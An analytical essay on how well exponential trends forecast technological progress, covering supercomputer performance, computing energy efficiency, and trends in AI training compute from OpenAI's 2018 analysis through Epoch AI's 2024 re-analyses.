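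Wright's and Moore's laws forecast about equally well because production usually grows exponentially as well. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), eliminating time makes cost proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. If cumulative production doubles every two years and cost halves every four, for example, each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%, and the two laws give identical forecasts. They diverge only when production growth changes, because Wright's law then predicts a change in how fast cost falls and Moore's law does not. The database contains few technologies whose annual production fell much, so it offers little evidence about which law would do better after such a change.

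*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's work, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and similar sizes. Agreement between a time trend and a production trend is therefore only weak evidence for either, since both are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

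Nagy and colleagues forecast from the fitted line, while Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value. The choice matters when the latest value is far from the line. Solar electricity costs had risen shortly before 2009, and Nagy and colleagues' forecast drops sharply in its first year only because it returns immediately to the long-run trend.

### The slowdown in supercomputers

Pooled results describe an average technology, but an individual series can still slow down permanently. One example is the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published twice a year since 1993. Its editors rank machines by their measured speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. Speeds are in floating-point operations per second (flop/s), with the prefixes tera, peta and exa for 10^12, 10^15 and 10^18.

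*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that performance grew 1.91x a year until 2008. After that, the slowest machine on the list improved by only 1.55x a year, so its doubling time rose from 13 to 19 months. The first two rows of the table show the paper's fitted rates. The other rates come from the first and last values of each period, some of which are from TOP500 slides (2018).

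| Series | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest machine | 1993 to 2008 | 1.91x |
| Slowest machine | 2008 to 2015 | 1.55x |
| Slowest machine | June 2014 to June 2018 | 1.52x |
| Slowest machine | June 2018 to November 2026 | 1.18x |
| All 500 combined | June 1993 to June 2013 | 1.84x |
| All 500 combined | June 2013 to June 2018 | 1.40x |
| All 500 combined | June 2018 to November 2026 | 1.39x |

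The date of the slowdown depends on which machines are measured. Performance growth slowed in June 2008 for the slowest machine, but only in June 2013 for all the machines combined. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey splits the record of the most powerful machines at 2009. Their performance doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years over the next decade.

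A long-run average hides the change. The slowest machine went from 422 million flop/s on the first list to 133.7 teraflop/s in June 2014, an average of 1.83x a year over 21 years. That is close to the old rate of 1.91x, although growth had been nearer 1.55x for the previous six years. After one year at the lower rate, performance is 19% below the old curve, and after six years it is lower by a factor of 3.5.

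Few people were watching the bottom of the TOP500 list in 2008, according to The Next Platform (2019). When the flattening later became clear, some observers attributed it to the recession, but the slower growth continued after the recession ended. In June 2014, six years after the break, The Register (2014) reported growth of 55% a year, compared with 90% between 1994 and 2008. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) noted a slowdown in the combined total, which had grown by 23% in a year. Random scatter does not explain the delay in recognizing the change, which Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, later called "a real clean break" between two stable exponential rates.

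The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Strohmaier and colleagues looked at new machines without special processors such as graphics chips, and separated each machine's performance into its number of processor sockets and the performance per socket. Performance per socket grew by a steady 1.45x a year both before and after 2008, as extra cores on each chip made up for cores that had stopped getting faster. The number of sockets grew 1.29x a year before 2008 and 1.07x a year afterwards. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, the new growth rate, so they concluded that the slowdown came mostly from machines adding sockets more slowly.

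In 2019 Strohmaier gave a more physical explanation, the end of Dennard scaling. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without increasing a chip's power consumption. Between about 2005 and 2007, current leaking from very small transistors began to overheat chips, and clock speeds levelled off. Commercial buyers, who own most of the machines at the bottom of the list, spent less or postponed purchases because new machines were poorer value. Government laboratories saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, which supported the combined total until 2013.

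This explanation fits the order of the breaks. However, since performance per socket did not slow, the end of Dennard scaling could have affected the list only indirectly, for instance by making each socket more expensive to buy or run. A forecaster in 2008 who tracked only the performance of individual processors would have missed the change.

Growth appears to have slowed further in the latest lists. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives a combined total of 19.57 exaflop/s for November 2026, only 4.4% more than in June, and 2.857 petaflop/s for the slowest machine. Only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began. The combined total was 31% higher than the 14.99 exaflop/s that TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives for the previous November. If the slowest machine's speed had kept growing at 1.91x a year since 1993, it would now be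 about 1 exaflop/s, some 360 times the actual figure.

But the list may no longer represent large computers as a whole. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's editors, who attribute part of the change to growth shifting into AI data centres. They cite an estimate that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. ITPro also cites an Epoch AI estimate from February 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5x a year. If the fastest-growing installations seldom enter the list, its growth rate falls even when growth in computing capacity does not slow. This could explain some of the drop since 2018, but so could slower progress in chips, and the list's totals don't show how much each contributed.

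### Koomey's trend in energy efficiency

In 2011, Koomey and three co-authors reported that the number of computations a computer performs per kilowatt-hour at full output had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s. A single exponential accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the logarithm of that number. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reported that the trend was regular because the physical changes that make computers faster, such as smaller components with less capacitance, also make them more efficient.

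By 2011, growth in the energy efficiency of computing had been slowing for about a decade. Koomey reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that his re-analysis of the 2011 data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000. Annual growth had fallen from 1.54x to 1.31x. Over ten years, the old rate would improve efficiency 76-fold and the new rate only 14-fold.

Koomey writes that he had not examined the years after 2000 in detail for the original paper. In March 2015, he and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD wrote that the trend had begun to end around 2000, in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces. The change was recognized about 15 years after it began and four years after the original paper, whose data contained it.

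An invented example shows why a single line was so uninformative. The record has evenly spaced values from 1946 to 2009, with a doubling time of 1.6 years until 2000 and 2.6 years afterwards. A single line fitted to the whole record has a doubling time of 1.63 years, barely different from the earlier 1.6. By 2009, efficiency is 4.5 times lower than the earlier trend implies, but this appears as a small bend at the end of a graph that covers an increase of more than a hundred billionfold.

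AMD's figures for 2008 to 2016 matched the revised rate, lying almost exactly on the line that Koomey had fitted to earlier data from after 2000. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to around 2000, several years earlier than The Next Platform does. This physical explanation supports the existence of a break in the trend, but it does not give a precise date to use in a test.

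Koomey and Naffziger also argue that efficiency at full output (peak efficiency) is the wrong measure for many devices, which spend most of the year idle or on standby. Efficiency in typical use, which accounts for those modes, improved faster than peak efficiency between 2008 and 2016. Joining the older peak figures to the newer typical-use figures would therefore hide part of the slowdown in peak efficiency.

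## OpenAI's 2018 compute trend and its failure after 2018

Koomey's trend had already slowed when he published it, and a better-known trend in AI did not last long after its publication. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. Within three years, a critic argued that this growth had almost stopped around the time OpenAI published.

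### Fifteen systems and one line

The 3.4-month doubling time comes from OpenAI's survey, whose counting methods are described earlier under the title of its chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The chart shows 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, in late 2017. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, while doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase.

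OpenAI did not strictly follow its rule of choosing compute-heavy results. Its chart includes DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, although by OpenAI's own count DQN used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, 200 times less than AlexNet. DQN's low value early in the series makes the fitted line steeper.

Measurement error was a smaller problem for most systems. When OpenAI estimated a system's compute using both of its methods, the results differed by at most about 40%. But the figure of 79 petaflop/s-days for the machine-translation system includes a guess. OpenAI knew only that the production version needed between 10 and 100 times as much compute as the version with a published training time, so it multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. The true value could be between 25 and 250 petaflop/s-days.

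OpenAI gave no confidence interval for the slope. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, later fitted 31 systems from the same period and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 6.2 months, or growth of 4x to 20x a year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original wording, which gave the doubling time as 3.5 months rather than 3.4. That difference in rounding changes a five-year forecast by about 40%.

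### Reasons to expect an end

OpenAI attributed the growth partly to faster chips but mainly to researchers using more of them at once. Most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and those from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and specialised hardware raised the limit on how many chips researchers could use at once. OpenAI wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, and thought it could last several more years. It also warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips.

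The limit was not far off. OpenAI believed that the largest runs used hardware with a purchase price in the single-digit millions of dollars, and it put the world's hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. At constant prices, growth of 11.5x a year turns a $5 million cluster into a $1 trillion one in five years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) examined this problem two months after OpenAI's post. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade even if compute per dollar doubled every two years.

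OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, used it to argue that human-level AI might be near. Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts. He argued that observers already knew roughly how fast AI systems had improved, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each unit of compute must have contributed less to that improvement than they thought.

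Suppose a measure of AI ability rises by 10 points a year, entirely because of compute. If compute grows 4x a year, it doubles twice, and each doubling adds 5 points. If it grows 11.5x a year, it doubles about 3.5 times, and each doubling adds only 2.8 points. If growth then fell to one doubling a year, expected annual progress would be 5 points under the 4x estimate but only 2.8 under the 11.5x estimate. Faster growth also reaches financial limits sooner. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level, unless something major changed.

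Garfinkel pointed out that people usually read fast-rising inputs this way in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that their spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed the same. In Garfinkel's view, the best case for the optimistic reading assumes that some known amount of compute would be enough to match the human brain, and that growth would reach that amount before hitting its limits. Faster growth would then bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years away to five. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could defend every step of that argument.

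This dispute is about what the trend means for AI's abilities, which checking the slope cannot settle. However, Garfinkel and Carey both gave reasons to expect a slowdown before any data showed one, which makes an apparent break in a short recent window more credible.

### Lyzhov's check

*"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Alex Lyzhov, April 2021) added estimates for recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten times between 2015 and 2018. The largest run was now GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Staying on the old trend line would have required a run roughly 100 times that size, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

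Ordinary estimation errors can't explain a gap of 100 times. The claim that growth had nearly stopped is weaker, because it compares GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, the record-holder from October 2017. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute, which implies a doubling time of more than four years. But AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, was some 30 times above the old trend. If that trend reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP in April 2021 and doubled every 3.4 months, it was at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP in October 2017.

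Growth from that point on the line to GPT-3 is roughly 4x a year, or between 3x and 6x if Lyzhov's factor of 100 is off by a factor of two. This probably overstates growth, because it starts at a fitted average and ends at a record. Starting from AlphaGo Zero understates growth, because that run was far above the line. Both calculations give growth well below 11.5x a year, but only the one starting from AlphaGo Zero shows a stall.

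Lyzhov could not rule out larger, unpublished runs. Lyzhov also noted the writer Gwern Branwen's suggestion that disruptions in supply and demand had caused part of the slowdown and might be temporary.

### How much compute AlphaStar used

The result also depended on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. In January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported, "The AlphaStar league was run for 14 days, using 16 TPUs for each agent." TPUs are Google's specialised AI processors. The league was a population of programs that improved by playing one another, and a DeepMind chart numbered its agents up to 600.

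In a comment on Lyzhov's post, a reader called Bucky cited an earlier calculation from the January announcement. It multiplied 600 agents by 16 TPUs, 14 days and 420 teraflop/s per TPU, then halved the result because the league had grown to 600 only gradually. This gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 12 times the total for AlphaGo Zero 15 months earlier. Compute would then have doubled about every four months, roughly in line with the OpenAI trend.

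Lyzhov had instead used figures for a later version, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), described in more detail. They trained 12 agents on 32 TPUs each for 44 days. Assuming that the processors achieved 33% of their peak speed, Lyzhov calculated:

12 × 32 × 44 days × 420 teraflop/s × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

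Around 2023, Robi Rahman, who helps collect data for Epoch AI, replied that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. A board carries four chips, and 420 teraflop/s is the speed of a board. Rahman's corrected figure was 6 × 10^22.

| Estimate (FLOP) | Agents | TPUs per agent | Days | Unit counted as a TPU | Relative to AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^24 | 600 | 16 | 14 | Board | 12x |
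| 2.0 × 10^23 | 12 | 32 | 44 | Board | 1x |
| 6 × 10^22 | 12 | 32 | 44 | Chip | 0.3x |

The highest estimate is probably too high. DeepMind explained that new competitors branched off from existing ones, which it then froze, so the 600 agents were not all learning at once. In the later version, 12 learning agents produced almost 900 distinct players. Lyzhov took the January sentence to mean 16 TPUs for the entire league, which would put that run at 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times below the earlier calculation. DeepMind did not publish how many agents were learning at once in January, so that run's figure could lie anywhere between the two.

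The evidence for Rahman's correction is less clear. Vinyals and colleagues wrote only of "tensor processing units". In 2019 The Register counted 384 units with eight cores each. A board has eight cores, but The Register also called the units chips.

Correcting the estimate of AlphaStar's compute from 2.0 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^22 doesn't change Lyzhov's verdict, because GPT-3 is the largest run under either estimate. The highest estimate would have overturned the verdict. It puts AlphaStar's compute at eight times GPT-3's, so the largest run would have grown by about 3.6 doublings since AlphaGo Zero instead of less than one.

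Most compute estimates differ by far less than the 40-fold range for AlphaStar. For one version of Image GPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI, Lyzhov calculated 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP and Epoch AI calculated 8.1 × 10^21, both from 2,500 chip-days. The AlphaStar range comes from disagreement about which agents were learning and what counts as one TPU, so the usual factor-of-2 allowance for measurement error would not have covered it.

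Another of Lyzhov's figures, for a version of Google's translation model GShard, contains an arithmetic error. The printed result is 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, but the inputs multiply to 2.6 × 10^23. The calculation also uses four cores per board instead of eight, so the corrected value is about 1.3 × 10^23. This is still below GPT-3's compute, so the conclusion doesn't change.

### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues had far more data than OpenAI or Lyzhov, including 93 systems from AlexNet to February 2022. They split these systems at AlphaZero, in December 2017, and proposed two interpretations. In the first, a single trend slowed slightly after 2017. In the second, large companies started a separate trend of very large models with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, while the compute used to train ordinary models kept growing at its earlier rate. Under the second interpretation, OpenAI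 would have measured an unusually steep slope because its line ran from ordinary early models to very large later ones.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time to December 2017 (months) | Doubling time from December 2017 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Regular-scale | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |

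The ranges in the table are 95% intervals. For all models together, they overlap almost completely, so the slopes are very weak evidence of a slowdown. Yet a single line fitted to the whole period has a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than that of either half. This is possible only if the level dropped in between. The fitted line for the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the second half starts at 5 × 10^19, a twentieth as much. The change of slope in the first reading is therefore mostly a drop in level. The AlphaGo systems may account for much of this drop, since they pull up the end of the first line.

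Sevilla and colleagues favoured the second reading partly because it seemed to describe the years after 2017 better, whereas Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not extend past 2017. They also thought a sharp increase in funding explained the large models, and cited cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

Neither reason is strong. The two trends were defined after the data from 2018 to 2022 had been seen, and adding a line with its own slope usually improves the fit. The cost estimates fall by 87% in three years, which looks more like a brief burst of spending than the start of a rising trend. The AlphaStar figure is also doubtful because The Register priced the same training at $3.2 million, and counting chips instead of boards would cut that to about $0.8 million.

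Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice. A model counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. If these logarithms followed a normal distribution, 22% of models would pass that threshold. In the data from 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) passed, so the size of the large-scale group is not evidence that it is separate from the rest.

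A clear gap in compute between ordinary and large models would be better evidence that they are two populations. But Sevilla and colleagues list 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably belong to either group, and they concede that they are "not confident in the distinction". Lower thresholds left the slopes much the same, which shows that the result does not depend on the exact cut-off but does not show that there are two populations. Company budgets could show whether the large models had a different funding source, but they were not public.

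The records alone do not show whether growth slowed after 2016 either, because the result depends on whether the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two successors to the first AlphaGo. The compute of record-setting models after 2016 doubled about once a year if they are included, but every 7.5 months if they are not, which is close to the 7.2 months before 2016. Excluding them also increases the number of records from seven to nine, because some models that used less compute than these two then count as records.

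The two readings make different forecasts. From 2016 to 2022, the compute of regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months and that of large-scale models every 10.7 months. By early 2022, the large-scale trend line was only 30 times above the regular-scale one. If both rates had continued, the lines would have crossed in about 2027, and regular-scale models would have become the largest. For large-scale models to remain the largest, either their trend had to speed up or the regular-scale trend had to slow down.

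Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the slower growth of large models might be noise. They also suggested causes that could be temporary, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of building large computing clusters, as well as budget limits and undisclosed models.

### The forecasts against later models

The table tests each growth rate by extending it from GPT-3 to the dates of two later language models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

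| Growth rate | Doubling time (months) | Forecast for GPT-4 | Forecast for Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 trend | 3.4 | 14 times too high | 33 times too high |
| All models, after 2017 | 4.5 | 2.6 times too high | 4 times too high |
| All models, 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 | 10% too low | About right |
| Large-scale models, 2016 to 2022 | 10.7 | 8 times too low | 11 times too low |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 53 | 43 times too low | 96 times too low |

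These forecasts all start from the same model, so a different starting point would raise or lower them all together. No plausible change would make both the fastest and the slowest rates fit the data. OpenAI's trend did fail, as Lyzhov claimed, but the near-standstill that followed AlphaGo Zero was temporary.

The slow trend for large models did not last either. The 95% interval for its doubling time from 2016 to 2022 was 7.9 to 25.6 months, but compute doubled about every 5.7 months between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra. The interval for large-scale models after December 2017, 5.4 to 14.6 months, includes that rate, although the central estimate of 8.7 months was too slow. Seven years of data beginning with AlphaGo gave a worse forecast than four years of data that excluded most AlphaGo systems.

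The first reading was more accurate, though it underestimated the slowdown. Epoch AI's 2024 re-analysis and a 2023 analysis by Andrew Lohn both found that compute growth at the frontier slowed in about 2017 or 2018, and Epoch AI put the slower rate at around 4x a year. The estimated size of the slowdown still depends on whether the fit includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data.

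## Epoch AI's 2024 check of the training compute trend

In May 2024, Epoch AI checked its own trend against recent models. Its 2022 analysis, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, had found that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4x a year from 2010. Epoch AI refitted the trend using 333 estimates instead of 98 and found growth of 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. When it fitted only models released since February 2022, it found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Epoch AI noted that the second interval was wide and took the two results to suggest that the trend had held.

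The central estimates agree well, but the data from the recent window could have ruled out only a very large change. The window's interval includes growth of 2x and 8x a year, and even OpenAI's 2018 rate of 11.5x. Five years of growth would multiply compute by 8 at the lower limit and by 229,000 at the upper limit. If growth had fallen to 2x a year, an interval this wide would still have included 4.1x about 70% of the time.

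The long-run figure could not have revealed such a change either. If growth had fallen to 2x a year in February 2022, the rate fitted to the whole period would have dropped only from 4.1x to about 3.7x.

Epoch AI had also added estimates for models from before February 2022. These were probably around 100 of the 235 added estimates, since a later version of the list contains about 140 notable models from February 2022 to May 2024. The 2024 check therefore measured the old trend again as well as extending it.

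### Why the recent interval is so wide

On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the recent window is about 9.5 times as wide as the one for the full period (ln(11.8/1.5) is 2.06, and ln(4.6/3.7) is 0.22). The slope-error formula predicts a ratio close to this. The full period is 6.4 times as long as the recent window, so with a steady release rate the error would be 6.4^1.5, or about 16, times as large in the recent window.

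But releases became more frequent over time. The later list has five models from 2010 and more than 60 from 2023, and over a third of those up to May 2024 date from the last 27 months. Using these counts in the formula lowers the predicted ratio to about 10.5. Accounting for how dates bunch towards the end of the long series lowers it further, to about 8, because bunched dates determine a slope less precisely than evenly spread ones. Rounding in the published intervals explains part of the remaining gap.

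A larger problem is that the models scatter widely around the trend line. The typical notable model in the 2024 analysis was off the line by a factor of about 60, compared with 2.5 in the earlier worked example on statistical power. The list mixes commercial products with small academic experiments. For November 2022, for instance, it includes both GPT-3.5, at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a small DeepMind language model, at 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly 20 million times less. With this much scatter, detecting a fall in growth from 4x to 2x a year with 80% power takes almost four years, even with 60 new models a year.

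The published intervals may also be too narrow, because some labeled 90% may actually be 80% intervals. The article's appendix describes its ranges as 80% intervals but labels the table columns "90% CI". The interval for the growth rate of recent top language models is labeled 90% in the main text and 80% in the summary table, with the same limits. The bootstrap range of 3.74x to 4.62x mentioned earlier covers the middle 80% of slopes, but it rounds to the 3.7x to 4.6x that the article calls a 90% interval. If the interval for recent top language models is an 80% interval, the 90% interval would be about 1.1x to 16x.

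### Four curves for the same data

Epoch AI also tested whether an exponential was the right curve. It compared a single exponential with a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential that allows both a jump and a change of slope, and a hyperbolic curve. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate keeps rising, and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date.

For the kinked and discontinuous curves, Epoch AI tried many break dates, excluding any that left fewer than ten models on either side, and kept the one with the lowest BIC, the score that penalises extra parameters. It also ran a ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the models into ten groups, fitting each curve to nine, and measuring the squared error on the tenth, with each group held out in turn. The nine groups usually include models released later than some in the tenth, so this method measures how well a curve fills gaps in the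 record, not how well it forecasts.

| Curve for notable models | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth a year | Break date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 1,351.9 | 3.27 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | None |
| Kinked | 1,358.1 | 3.27 | 5.6x (3.9x to 107,000x) | December 2018 (November 2013 to October 2023) |
| Discontinuous | 1,361.3 | 3.28 | 4.6x (2.4x to 162 million x) | December 2018 (April 2013 to October 2023) |
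| Hyperbolic | 1,354.5 | 3.24 | Not constant | None |

The single exponential has the lowest BIC and the hyperbolic curve has the lowest cross-validation error, but neither result is secure. When Epoch AI resampled the data 1,000 times, the kinked curve had a lower BIC than the single exponential in 42% of the samples, and the discontinuous curve did in 46%. A chi-squared test favoured these two curves over the single exponential, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.008. On their own, those values would reject the single exponential at the 5% level, but they don't correct for the search over break dates. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

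The upper limits for recent growth are implausibly high. Growth of 107,000x a year would mean doubling every three weeks. These values appear because, in some resampled datasets, the lowest BIC comes from a break near the end of the series, so the recent slope depends on a few months of models. The ten-model minimum prevents the search from fitting a line to two or three points, but it doesn't require the models to span a minimum length of time. At 60 models a year, ten models can be released in two months. Even if they were spread over six months, the standard error of a separately fitted slope would be nearly four orders of magnitude a year. Requiring two or three years of data on each side of the break would have removed these values, but the search would then have missed any recent break.

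### Which models count as frontier

Forecasts usually concern the largest training runs, and the estimated growth rate for these depends on how the analyst picks them. In 2022, Epoch AI picked them by how far they were above the average. When it switched to a top-ten rule, the estimate from the same data rose from 3.7x to 5.3x a year.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found the same problem when they studied training costs in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Most of their selection rules gave similar growth rates, but selecting models by their distance above the compute trend gave a flatter line. They explain that this rule sets an artificially flat floor and excludes many earlier models. The rule also depends on how many small models the database includes, because those models help determine the trend, whereas a top-ten rule depends only on whether the database includes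 the largest models.

The growth rate barely changed when Epoch AI varied the number of models counted as frontier from 5 to 20, staying between 5.15x and 5.44x. However, any fixed number becomes more selective as more models are released. Ten models were a much larger share of releases in the early 2010s than in 2023, so the growth of the field could explain some of the gap between 5.3x for frontier models and 4.1x for all notable models.

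*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a policy paper that used Epoch AI's data, applied a third rule, keeping every model with at least 10% of the previous record-holder's compute. (Epoch AI describes the rule as keeping models "within 10%" of the record, which would admit far fewer.) A kinked line with a slowdown had a BIC 32 points lower than a straight line. Using the Akaike information criterion, Lohn put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million.

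Those figures overstate the certainty, because Lohn's rule is sensitive to single records. AlphaGo Zero, at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the estimates of the time, raised the threshold for including later models to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's later list, no model reached that threshold until September 2019. The rule therefore leaves almost two years empty just after the supposed break, then admits models with as little as a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Under a top-ten rule, AlphaGo Zero takes one of the ten places and has much less influence on which other models count.

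Lohn also pointed to OpenAI's GPT series, where the gaps between successive models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, compute growth did slow, from about 730x per year between GPT-1 and GPT-2 to 53x between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and 4.5x between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But GPT-1 was a small model, and others in the field already used hundreds of times as much compute. OpenAI's compute could therefore grow very fast until the company reached the frontier with GPT-3, and the rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is close to the general trend.

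Language models as a group also grew quickly and then slowed. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024. In the best kinked fit to the ten largest models at each date, growth slows to 5.0x a year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x) in June 2020, the month after GPT-3 was released. A forecaster who extended the 9.5x rate would have treated a temporary catch-up as a permanent trend.

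### The slowdown around 2018

Epoch AI's own frontier series also shows a slowdown. A kinked line that leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero breaks in January 2018 and grows 4.2x a year afterwards. Its BIC is 21 points below that of a single exponential, and it won in every resampled dataset. The recent rate changes with the choice of curve and the treatment of the two AlphaGo models:

| Growth a year after the 2018 break | AlphaGo models included | AlphaGo models excluded |
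|---|---|---|
| Kinked curve | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Discontinuous curve | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

After five years, the highest of these rates gives more than six times as much compute as the lowest. The discontinuous curves give faster recent growth because a one-off change in level accounts for part of the slowdown. The discontinuous curve has the lower BIC with the AlphaGo models included, but without them the kinked curve's BIC is lower by less than two points. Epoch AI preferred the kinked curve without the AlphaGo models and warned that neither the growth rate nor the break date was robust.

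Cross-validation gives weaker support for the slowdown than BIC does. Without the AlphaGo models, the kink lowers the error only from 0.53 to 0.51, and the discontinuous curve raises it to 0.54. For Google DeepMind's largest models, the discontinuous curve had a BIC 34 points lower than the single exponential but a higher cross-validation error, and Epoch AI kept the single exponential. By that standard, the evidence for a break in the frontier series is reasonable but far from conclusive.

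The AlphaGo models have so much influence because of where they are in the series. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists them as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, with over ten times the compute of any earlier model. Both date from 2017, just before the break, so they make growth look faster before it and slower after it.

Epoch AI excluded the AlphaGo systems partly because game-playing systems are unlike most modern AI models. The other reason was the compute they used to simulate games, which may count as training compute depending on how training is defined. Including it means counting the work of producing AlphaGo's training data, which nobody counts for a language model trained on human writing.

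Epoch AI's later list has estimates of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master, both at least 300 times lower than the 2024 values. Leaving out the simulated games would produce such a reduction, though the list includes no explanation for the revision. At the new values, the two models would still rank among the ten largest at their release, but a Google translation system from 2016 would have about ten times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. An analyst using the new list would not have to decide whether to exclude the two AlphaGo models as outliers.

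Epoch AI suggested an explanation for the slowdown, though it was not confident in it. Until about 2018, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this is right, the slowdown was a single adjustment, and growth near 4x could continue.

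Lohn instead attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns. Lohn estimated that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of a model's programs that worked from about 64% to 74%, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91%. If rising costs and diminishing returns did slow growth, they should continue to do so as budgets rise.

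Spending up to the end of 2023 fits Epoch AI's account better. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware and energy for training frontier models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Developers were still rapidly increasing their spending years after the supposed break. Lohn's data ended in November 2023, a month before Google released Gemini Ultra, whose estimated training compute was more than twice that of GPT-4.

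### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

Epoch AI tested its estimate of 4x to 5x annual growth by extrapolating from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It also repeated the test with growth rates fitted only to data from before June 2020, which were 3.2x a year for notable models (interval 2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (interval 5.9x to 8.0x).

| Growth rate | Data behind the rate | GPT-4 (10^25 FLOP) | Gemini Ultra (10^25 FLOP) |
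|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | Notable models to June 2020 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4x | Low end of the range from data to May 2024 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5x | High end of the range from data to May 2024 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
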